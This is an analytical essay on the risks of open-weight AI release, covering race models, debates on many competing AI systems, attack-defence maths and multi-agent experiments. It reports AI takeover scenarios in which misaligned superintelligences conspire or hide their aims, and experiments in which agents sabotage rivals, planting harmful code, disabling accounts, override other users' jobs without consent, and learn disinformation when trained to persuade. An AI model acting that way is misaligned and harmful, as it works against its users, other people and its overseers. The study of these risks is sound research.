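Ignorance is the safest condition throughout the model. Public information is riskier than private information when enmity is at its maximum, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the last row of the table shows an exception. With private information, only weak teams take risks. If skill matters a lot, a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams than when there are two, so the risk falls from 3% to 1%.

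Openness could affect several parts of the model, and it does not always raise the risk. Published methods and weights may bring more teams close to the frontier. They also narrow the differences in skill between teams, which amounts to a lower *μ*. With five hostile teams and no information, halving *μ* from 4 to 2 raises the risk from 20% to 60%. Rivals can also learn from releases and technical reports how far a developer has got. However, the paper lists sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. In the simplest case the risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so if sharing doubled the number of teams and halved their enmity, the risk would stay the same. Nobody has measured how much sharing changes either quantity.

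The model also omits much that matters for open release. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas today several developers release new AI models every few months and can learn from small failures. It counts only teams that might win. Most people who download Kimi K3 could not train a frontier model, so a million downloads do not add a million teams to the race. The model is more useful for explaining why a developer might skip tests than for predicting what the many people who get a copy of the resulting AI will do with it.

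### What openness adds to ordinary competition

A world with no open-weight models would still have much of this competition. Customers of a closed model can write their own instructions, attach tools and leave out human review, so variants multiply there too. Closed companies compete for those customers and may lose them by refusing too many requests. Hendrycks's selection argument and most of Critch's stories apply even to a few rival companies that release no weights. Moonshot was already competing with its American rivals before it released K3's weights. Anyone who finds these arguments convincing also has reason to worry about closed companies, which a ban on open weights would not address.

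Openness changes what anyone can do once trouble appears. The operator of a closed model can retrain it or cut off a class of users, and the change reaches every agent on its service at once. In the selection model, this is a penalty that applies to all agents, with no privately run half that escapes it. But the operator may not want to impose it, because heavy users bring in revenue. If there are five operators and four are strict, the reckless customers will move to the fifth. Still, five companies can reach an agreement or obey a regulator in a way that an unknown number of private owners cannot.

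Openness also shortens the top developer's lead over its rivals. Bostrom thought a developer needs a lead to accept safety measures that slow its AI down. A long lead would also give it time to negotiate with its rivals. Closed developers also lose their lead when staff change jobs, or when rivals work out the same ideas or distil a closed model from its outputs. Open release speeds up this loss, and how much depends on how good the open models are.

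Open release can also reduce some risks. A single company is less likely to end up in control of the technology if others hold comparable models, a danger the race model leaves out. In a closed market, a failure can reach all of a model's users at once, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did, although the operator can also reverse it for all of them. Open release might increase diversity, because owners change their copies, or reduce it, because many developers build on the same few models. Bostrom judged the net effect on diversity ambiguous.

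The need for chips limits the number of competing agents in practice. Thousands of K3 agents would be expensive to run, and few people own enough specialised chips for even one copy of the model. Most users will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts if it chooses to or the law requires it. Nobody can supervise people who run a model on their own computers, but for now they mostly use weaker models that can run on a laptop.

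## The argument that many AI systems keep one another in check

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects many independently owned AI agents to keep one another in check, whereas critics of open release fear such agents because nobody can keep all of them in check. Zuckerberg set out his view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Sam Altman had given a short version of the same argument in 2015. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that by September 2026 Altman had joined Dario Amodei and Elon Musk in calling for "pacing" AI development, while Zuckerberg had not.

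### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could not be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and it would have to favour some people's values over others'. He would rather give everyone a superintelligent agent and let competing interests limit what anyone can do, much as institutions check one another in a democracy.

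He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking. If only one person had a superhuman hacker, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, owners would use theirs to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

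Both sides in a court case follow the same rules and have time to answer, whereas a hacker chooses the target and the moment and gives no notice. Equal access to AI therefore makes computers safer only if their owners can repair weaknesses before attackers use them.

Zuckerberg also argues that free societies let people own tools that can do harm, and rely on the police and the army having more of them. He likewise expects defenders to run the same AI models as criminals on far more computing power, and sometimes to have better models. He wants developers to give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that its engineers can start patching critical systems before the models are released.

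He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check those models. His position is nearly the reverse of the critics', who worry about models escaping their developers' control.

Most of this argument does not require open weights. Meta plans to offer agents to billions of people through its own service, where users would control their agents only as far as Meta allows. Zuckerberg supports open release and promises that Meta will resume publishing some models, but a billion agents running on one company's computers would not act as independent checks. He also promises a private mode that Meta cannot see into, which would protect users from the company but also stop it from noticing misuse.

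In *Balance of terror*, published in Open Forum, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute criticises the essay. He writes that strategists spent careers looking for a stable arrangement between two nuclear powers, whereas Zuckerberg proposes one among 8.3 billion players. Even if a balance exists, he argues, the world might suffer terrible damage before reaching it. Wroe also disputes that the only choice is between open access and concentrated power, since elected governments can regulate AI without monopolising it.

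The nuclear comparison is only partly fair. Peace between nuclear powers depends on the threat of retaliation, which gets harder to manage as more countries acquire the weapons. But fixing a flaw in a computer program stops everyone who would have exploited it, however many attackers there are. Whether the balance Zuckerberg describes is stable therefore depends largely on how often defenders can block an attack by fixing the weakness it exploits.

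### A system that outgrows the others

Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI poses a serious difficulty for this argument. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a laboratory that devotes little computing power to this will fall behind. He supposes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a small fraction of the world's computing power.

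If an AI system has a share *f* of all computing power and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everyone else, it has more effective computing power than everyone else combined when *fm* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1). This threshold is just under 1% when *m* is 100 and about 9% when *m* is 10.

He sees two ways to keep a balance. Several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and their systems might check one another, though he doubts anyone can count on those systems to be benevolent. Alternatively, companies could build so much computing power that they keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals.

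A majority of the world's computing power is not enough by itself, because 1% running on methods a hundred times better would outweigh the other 99% running on old ones. Zuckerberg's plan therefore depends on improvements reaching people's agents almost as soon as the self-improving system finds them. A system with aims of its own might withhold the improvements. Its owners might too, since Meta's essay describes even a two-month lead over competitors as valuable.

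### The dangers of a single controller

The case for many AI systems rests partly on the dangers of putting one organisation in charge of advanced AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post connected with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research in this area, describes several. The organisation's values might become permanent, and ruthless people would compete hardest to run it. Thieves and extortionists would have a single target. Fewer outsiders would test its systems, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to escape notice. Rival states that expected the organisation to take over might attack while they still could.

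The post grants that a world of many AI systems has its own dangers, including the spread of biological weapons and competition that leaves everyone worse off. It claims only that the alternatives are understudied.

One of its examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. The designers gave each component access only to what it needs for its task, and proved mathematically that the components stay isolated, so a hacker who takes over one component gains little. This is a good model of safety without a central guard, but it depends on limiting what each part may do. A thousand copies of one open model, each with access to its owner's email and bank account, would lack that protection despite having many owners.

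### Buterin's defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power but doesn't think that distributing AI is enough. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that decentralised societies thrive when defence is easy. When attack is easier, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently. He therefore wants to accelerate defensive technologies in particular, and to choose those that work without a trusted central authority.

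He has little confidence in central authorities because they can cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent. He points to government-funded virus research, which may have started the Covid pandemic. He also points to armies, which safety laws usually exempt and which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophic AI.

Even so, he would like the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips, but not ordinary laptops, would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. He would try legal liability first, perhaps including liability for people whose poorly secured equipment an AI takes over. He regards both measures as temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

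In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin applies this thinking to the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

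His defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security without being puppets of the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack all of them at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist. He admits that he is more optimistic about preventing hacking than most specialists. He expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it. He wants people to guard against manipulation with an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them when something is trying to mislead them.

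He concludes that defence is hopeless mainly where one actor gets far ahead, and that hostility to open models therefore becomes riskier. But he still wants superintelligence to come later, and does not think that publishing a model excuses speeding up frontier development.

Buterin prefers strengthening everyone's defences, which he calls "armor the sheep", to hunting down every attacker. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that this is better where possible, but noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't practical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubted that people would build the defences in time. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of delusions other AIs had encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

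### What more computing power buys

A small contest model is enough to test Zuckerberg's claim about computing power. Suppose an attacker puts effort *a* into a target, the defender puts effort *d* into protecting it, and the attack succeeds with probability

*a*/(*a* + *d*).

If the attacker's effort *a* is 1 and the defender's effort *d* is 100, the attacker's chance of success is 1/101, or about 1%. If the defender has to split the same effort evenly over 1,000 targets, each gets 0.1, and an attacker who concentrates on one target succeeds with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. With 100 targets, the attacker's chance is 50%.

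If the defender can put all its effort into one fix and copy it to every target, the full 100 again protects each target.

| What the defender protects | Defensive effort at the target | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 target | 100 | 1% |
| 100 separate targets | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 separate targets | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 targets that share one fix | 100 | 1% |

An attacker who doesn't care which attack succeeds can do even better against separate defences by spreading effort across many targets. Putting a thousandth of a unit of effort into each of 1,000 targets gives a 1% chance of success at each, or about ten expected successes. This can work for a fraudster, but not for a spy who wants one company's secrets.

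Software is the obvious example of a fix that can be copied, because a developer can repair a program once and send the update to everyone. But some users go without the update for a while, a period called the patch gap. If 5% of targets have not installed the fix, an attacker who picks a target at random has a 5.5% chance of success, while one who can tell which targets are unprotected still has a 91% chance.

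So Zuckerberg's claim holds for only some threats. More computing power helps defenders greatly when it produces something they can easily copy, but much less when they must guard each place or person separately.

### What happens as both sides grow

In the contest formula, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so it stays the same if cheaper AI doubles both. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that in many conflicts, growth on both sides changes the outcome even when the ratio stays the same.

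One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, while the defender finds and removes *D*. For *A* and *D* up to *N*, the attacker can expect to be left with

*S* = *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. With 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 100, the attacker has 90. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250. If each finds 900, the attacker is back to 90, and if each finds all of them, none is left. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Later the defender has removed nearly everything the attacker could find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

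The advantage in computing power that Zuckerberg describes makes the bad period milder but does not remove it. If the defender finds *r* times as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker's stock of flaws peaks at *N*/(4*r*). With *N* = 1,000, the peak is 250 when the sides are equal, 25 when the defender finds ten times as many, and 2.5 when it finds a hundred times as many, though an attacker may need only one flaw.

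The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but people keep writing software. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders benefit if their discoveries overlap more with attackers'. Supporters of open models could therefore argue, though Zuckerberg does not, that when both sides search with the same model, a defender who searches first and patches quickly can expect to fix much of what an attacker would find.

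Defenders win in the end only if they can cover every line of attack, and in missile defence they probably cannot. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100. Growth on both sides therefore always favours the attacker.

Defenders also have to invest in AI. Leading technology companies do, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favourable result is no evidence that slower organisations will be safe if their attackers adopt AI and they don't. Even if everyone has access to the superhuman security expert Zuckerberg describes, some organisations may not use it.

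More investment might even weaken the defender's position. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a contest in which offensive AI both strengthens attacks and makes defensive AI less effective. The second effect matters more as the defender relies more on AI, so an initial advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. The two results are compatible if they describe different defences. For example, attackers can learn to evade a detection system, but they can't exploit a flaw that a developer has removed.

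Having many agents also increases the number of attacks, but speed may matter more. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) found that the chance of at least one breach is more sensitive to the relative speed of attack and defence than to the number of attacks. Suppose, for example, that an attacker must pass ten barriers before anyone detects it, and has a one-in-three chance of passing each. A thousand attempts then give a 1.7% chance of a breach, and ten thousand give 16%. If faster attackers have a one-in-two chance at each barrier, a thousand attempts give a 62% chance.

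Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers or locking accounts. The delay gives them time to notice the intruder, even though the same kind of delay holds careful owners back in competition.

### When publishing helps the defender

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics answered with an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

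Shevlane and Dafoe first argue that publication helps attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Open weights extend this group to people who could never have trained a model themselves.

On the defenders' side, what matters is whether a solution exists and how cheaply it spreads. Software does well on both counts. Other fields do worse:

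- **Locks:** In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks one building at a time.
- **Nuclear weapons:** A centrifuge design helps someone to make a bomb and does nothing to help anyone build a better shelter.
- **Voices:** Criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful and which no update can change.

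Many uses of AI resemble the last example, because AI can take a human's place in ordinary dealings. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and public oversight, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether release is good overall.

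They also reject the common defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This standard is stricter than marginal risk, under which each release looks less harmful as the number of similar models already available grows.

### Biology

Biology is the hardest case for the view that defenders will keep up. Amodei's example of a multi-year defence, mentioned in Anthropic's July statement, was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid vaccines. That programme was exceptionally fast, but people still had to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccines. A vaccine can be made for everyone, but only slowly, and more computing power would shorten only part of the process.

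A more capable model does not always defeat a weaker one either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable AI for predicting protein behaviour may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage, though the report treats the wider balance between attack and defence as an open question.

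The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who generally favours open source, has argued that in the long run human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now, even if people learn to protect buildings and networks against new weapons.

Buterin's answer is to change people's surroundings as well as their bodies. Filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air without anyone needing to know which virus is in it. He estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects around 15 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number below one and the outbreak would die out.

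The estimate is rough, and it depends on nearly everyone taking part. If half of all transmission happened in places that never clean their air, cleaner air would reduce transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and all the measures together would reduce it by a factor of 7.2 instead of 18. Each case of measles would still lead to about two more. These measures would be worth having against ordinary diseases too, but somebody has to install them years before an attack.

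Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about hacking. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if harmful examples appeared. Wroe replies that a strategy which needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for the others. That goes too far, since software fixes are easier to copy than medical treatments, but the exception does mean that the balance of power is not a general argument for releasing every model.

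### Whose side the agents would be on

The argument assumes that agents serve the people who own them. Zuckerberg defines alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals within legal and safety limits. He argues that people will not trust an agent with their affairs until developers have solved alignment, so billions of users would be proof that they had solved it. Yet people can trust an agent that misleads them, and Hendrycks argued that buyers may reward an agent for telling them what they like to hear.

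Kokotajlo replied to Buterin that in the darker version of *AI 2027* nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The personal AI meant to protect its owner from manipulation would then be no more loyal than other AIs. Another commenter pointed out that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems on similar data by similar methods, so the systems could have the shared flaws that Bostrom feared. Governments might also be unable to tell that the AIs were neglecting the most important defences.

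In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A commenter called GideonF replied that one of them might do better by siding with humans. Three conspirators might each get a third of the world's future resources, while humans could offer a defector 80%. If the conspiracy succeeds with probability *q* and the defector receives its 80% with probability *p*, defecting is better when 0.8*p* > *q*/3, or when *p* is more than about 42% of *q*.

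On those numbers, humans would not need to be more likely to win. But Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer so much, and Thane Ruthenis objected that they could not enforce such a deal. A superintelligence could accept their help and betray them once it no longer needed them. The chance of keeping AIs divided therefore depends on people retaining something the AIs need, such as control over power stations and chip factories.

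Loyal agents can also fail to check one another, because colluding on prices benefits their owners. The competing interests in Zuckerberg's argument protect outsiders only where the agents' owners have a reason to compete. The next section covers experiments with competing agents that show how readily current models collude.

### Six months of warning

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, Scott Alexander defends a more limited optimism. He criticised OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015 but is now neutral about open weights. He explains that in 2015 he and others imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, which would let anyone become a leading developer. People who download today's models can use them but mostly can't build better ones.

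Alexander estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If developers have made the closed models safe by the time open ones become dangerous, this lag provides about six months' warning, and the closed models can then help with the defence.

Kokotajlo used the same figure to argue the opposite. He feared that during a rapid takeoff, trustworthy AIs six months behind an untrustworthy leader would lose. The two positions are consistent because Alexander assumes the safe systems are ahead, while Kokotajlo assumes they are behind. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought a six-month lag might be tolerable even then, since an AI would need years to build the factories and other physical means for a takeover. But defenders also need time for physical work, and six months, though long enough to patch a great deal of software, is far too short to refit the world's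 buildings.

Alexander also argues that governments dislike paying to prevent disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after a small one. He concludes that early action is worth the political difficulty only when the first sign of trouble would come too late. He puts a superintelligent takeover in this category, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready.

He does not put hacking there, because he expects that criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments would then ban such models long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about biological weapons, but notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The first AI-assisted attack might kill two people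 instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to bring about a ban.

The argument's weak point, as Alexander acknowledges, is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. If effectiveness doubled every month, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine months. With an average of one attempt a year, the chance of no attempts in those nine months is *e*^(−0.75), or about 47%. With four attempts a year, it is about 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make an early warning more likely, and he thinks the hacking alone would get people's attention.

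For a small attack to serve as a warning, investigators would also have to discover that an AI had helped, which is harder when the attacker ran an open model privately. And since a ban would not remove existing copies, it would come in time only if every model already released, including the one used in the first small attack, was still too weak to help with a large one.

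## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Critics of open release predict that competition will favour unrestrained agents, while supporters predict that rival agents will restrain one another. Researchers have begun to test such claims by placing groups of AI agents in simulated offices, markets and election campaigns. Most groups have fewer than a hundred agents, and most of the agents run on closed models.

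*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents fail. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but don't achieve it. In conflict, they want different outcomes and do damage pursuing them. In collusion, they cooperate at the expense of outsiders. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, a channel for private messages may help a team divide up its work, but it also helps sellers fix prices.

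### Teams with a common goal

A team of agents can behave less safely than one agent working alone, even if they all run on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

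No program could meet both goals in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 to meet the first goal, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

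The gap between teams and single agents varied widely by model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of the models changed in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to balance gaining page views with limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result from tests of single agents.

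Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer agent wrote its own part, and often none of them ran the finished program on real data. Some agents saw the program missing sick patients but left the problem alone because it lay outside their assignment. To measure this, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. For the news recommender, the explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

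Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. Peer review among the agents did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to make one programmer agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task and came close on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, worked for Opus 4.1 in a third task, writing consulting proposals.

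All the agents in this study were Claude models working for one owner, who could appoint a lead. When thousands of people run their own copies of a model, each could appoint a lead for their own team, but there is nobody to appoint one for all the teams.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game together. As the groups grew, a smaller fraction of the agents' contributions made it into the shared program, and this fraction fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mostly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its work accepted, though its games, like all the others, were bad.

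Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the program the same name. In another test, agents sharing a system that could run a limited number of jobs flooded it with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Bostrom feared that AIs running on the same code would share the same flaws, and these agents showed how all of them can make the same poor decision.

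Many agents can still be useful when the work divides easily. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and coordinate through a shared forum. The agents, which ran on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Agents working separately had found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. But roughly half of the 266 were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so a defender would gain from using both methods.

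Groups were much worse at using a fact that only one member knew. Anthropic gave four agents evidence that pointed to the right choice when combined, but the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This is a problem for the view that many AI systems will catch one another's mistakes, because the one agent that notices a danger also has to persuade the rest.

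### One agent for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something closer to Zuckerberg's proposal that everyone should have their own agent. Its experiments fall between miscoordination and conflict, since the users want different things but could all accept a compromise. In each of 77 scenarios, several people drew on one resource, and the experiments compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. The tests used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but all the agents in a team used the same model.

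In one environment, researchers' agents shared a budget of computing that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents shared the machines that test new code before a release. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where success meant both seeing the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost a place. The results for two Claude models were:

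| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code-testing machines (share of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments (success rate) | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

When agents sharing the computing budget could not message one another, they achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, agents that could not message one another usually did as well as those that could, or better, but they could still learn what the others had done by reading shared patient notes.

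In the computing task, most agents in the larger teams did nothing, which is a different problem from the frantic competition that critics describe. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action. In teams of sixteen, 10% and 25% did. The scenarios also changed with team size, so size may not explain the whole drop.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. This gives some support to the claim that restraint is a disadvantage, but the score covers the whole group and does not measure whether the interfering agent's own user benefited.

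In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, sometimes for a medical reason, and a single shared agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the final order was sent the request in nearly every run, but received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Another Claude model, acting as judge, found that agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, though the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.

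The best remedy depended on the task. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight did better than the single shared agent when a lead agent was told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the group order task, letting only a lead agent place the order helped no more than running the task again. Having the ordering system reject an order until the agent had read its messages helped more. When the researchers repeated failed runs with this rule, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when they repeated them without it. In the clinic task, firmer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%.

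The ordering rule matters for open release because the operator of a shared platform can impose it without controlling anyone's model. A restaurant's website could make every agent, including those that run on private machines, read its messages first. The single shared agent is harder to set up outside a laboratory, because people with competing interests would have to trust it with their requests.

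### Agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested conflict directly by giving three copies of one Claude model access to the same computer and telling each to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Over the next four hours, they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work.

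Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% ended in a truce. In several of those, the agents held a speed contest between the three languages and the losers gave way. Some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed it.

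These results are encouraging for supporters of a world with many agents, because Mythos 5, the newest model in the test, nearly always reached a truce. But all three agents were copies of Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether it would have reached a truce with Opus 4.6, or with a model whose owner had trained it never to give way. The agents that lost the speed contests also abandoned what their users had asked for. An owner who disliked that could fine-tune an open-weight model to give up less easily.

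### Training models to win an audience

The experiments described so far put models that were already trained into a difficult situation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to compete and then measured how their behaviour changed. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. The experiment is especially relevant to open release because they used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and changed them in a way that anyone who downloads them could copy.

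El and Zou had the models write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The audience was 20 invented characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each character read two competing messages, wrote some thoughts about them and chose one.

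El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two pitches for the same product, along with its reasoning for each. The audience votes, and the researchers discard the loser and train the model to make the winning pitch more probable. If *a* is the product description and *m* is the winning pitch with its reasoning, training reduces

−log *P*(*m* | *a*),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to writing *m* after reading *a*. Nothing in this formula rewards a false statement as such. But if the audience prefers a pitch that happens to contain one, the model learns to write more pitches like it.

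The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two pitches and *t*ᵢ is the written reaction of audience member *i*, training reduces

−log *P*(*m* | *a*) − Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂),

with the sum taken over all 20 members. The reactions contain more information than the votes do, since they may mention which part of a pitch was persuasive.

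El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version before the same kind of audience. They also had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of misconduct. In the table below, "extra wins" is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. The last three columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. Where two numbers appear together, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

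| Task and misconduct | Model | Extra wins | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
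| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

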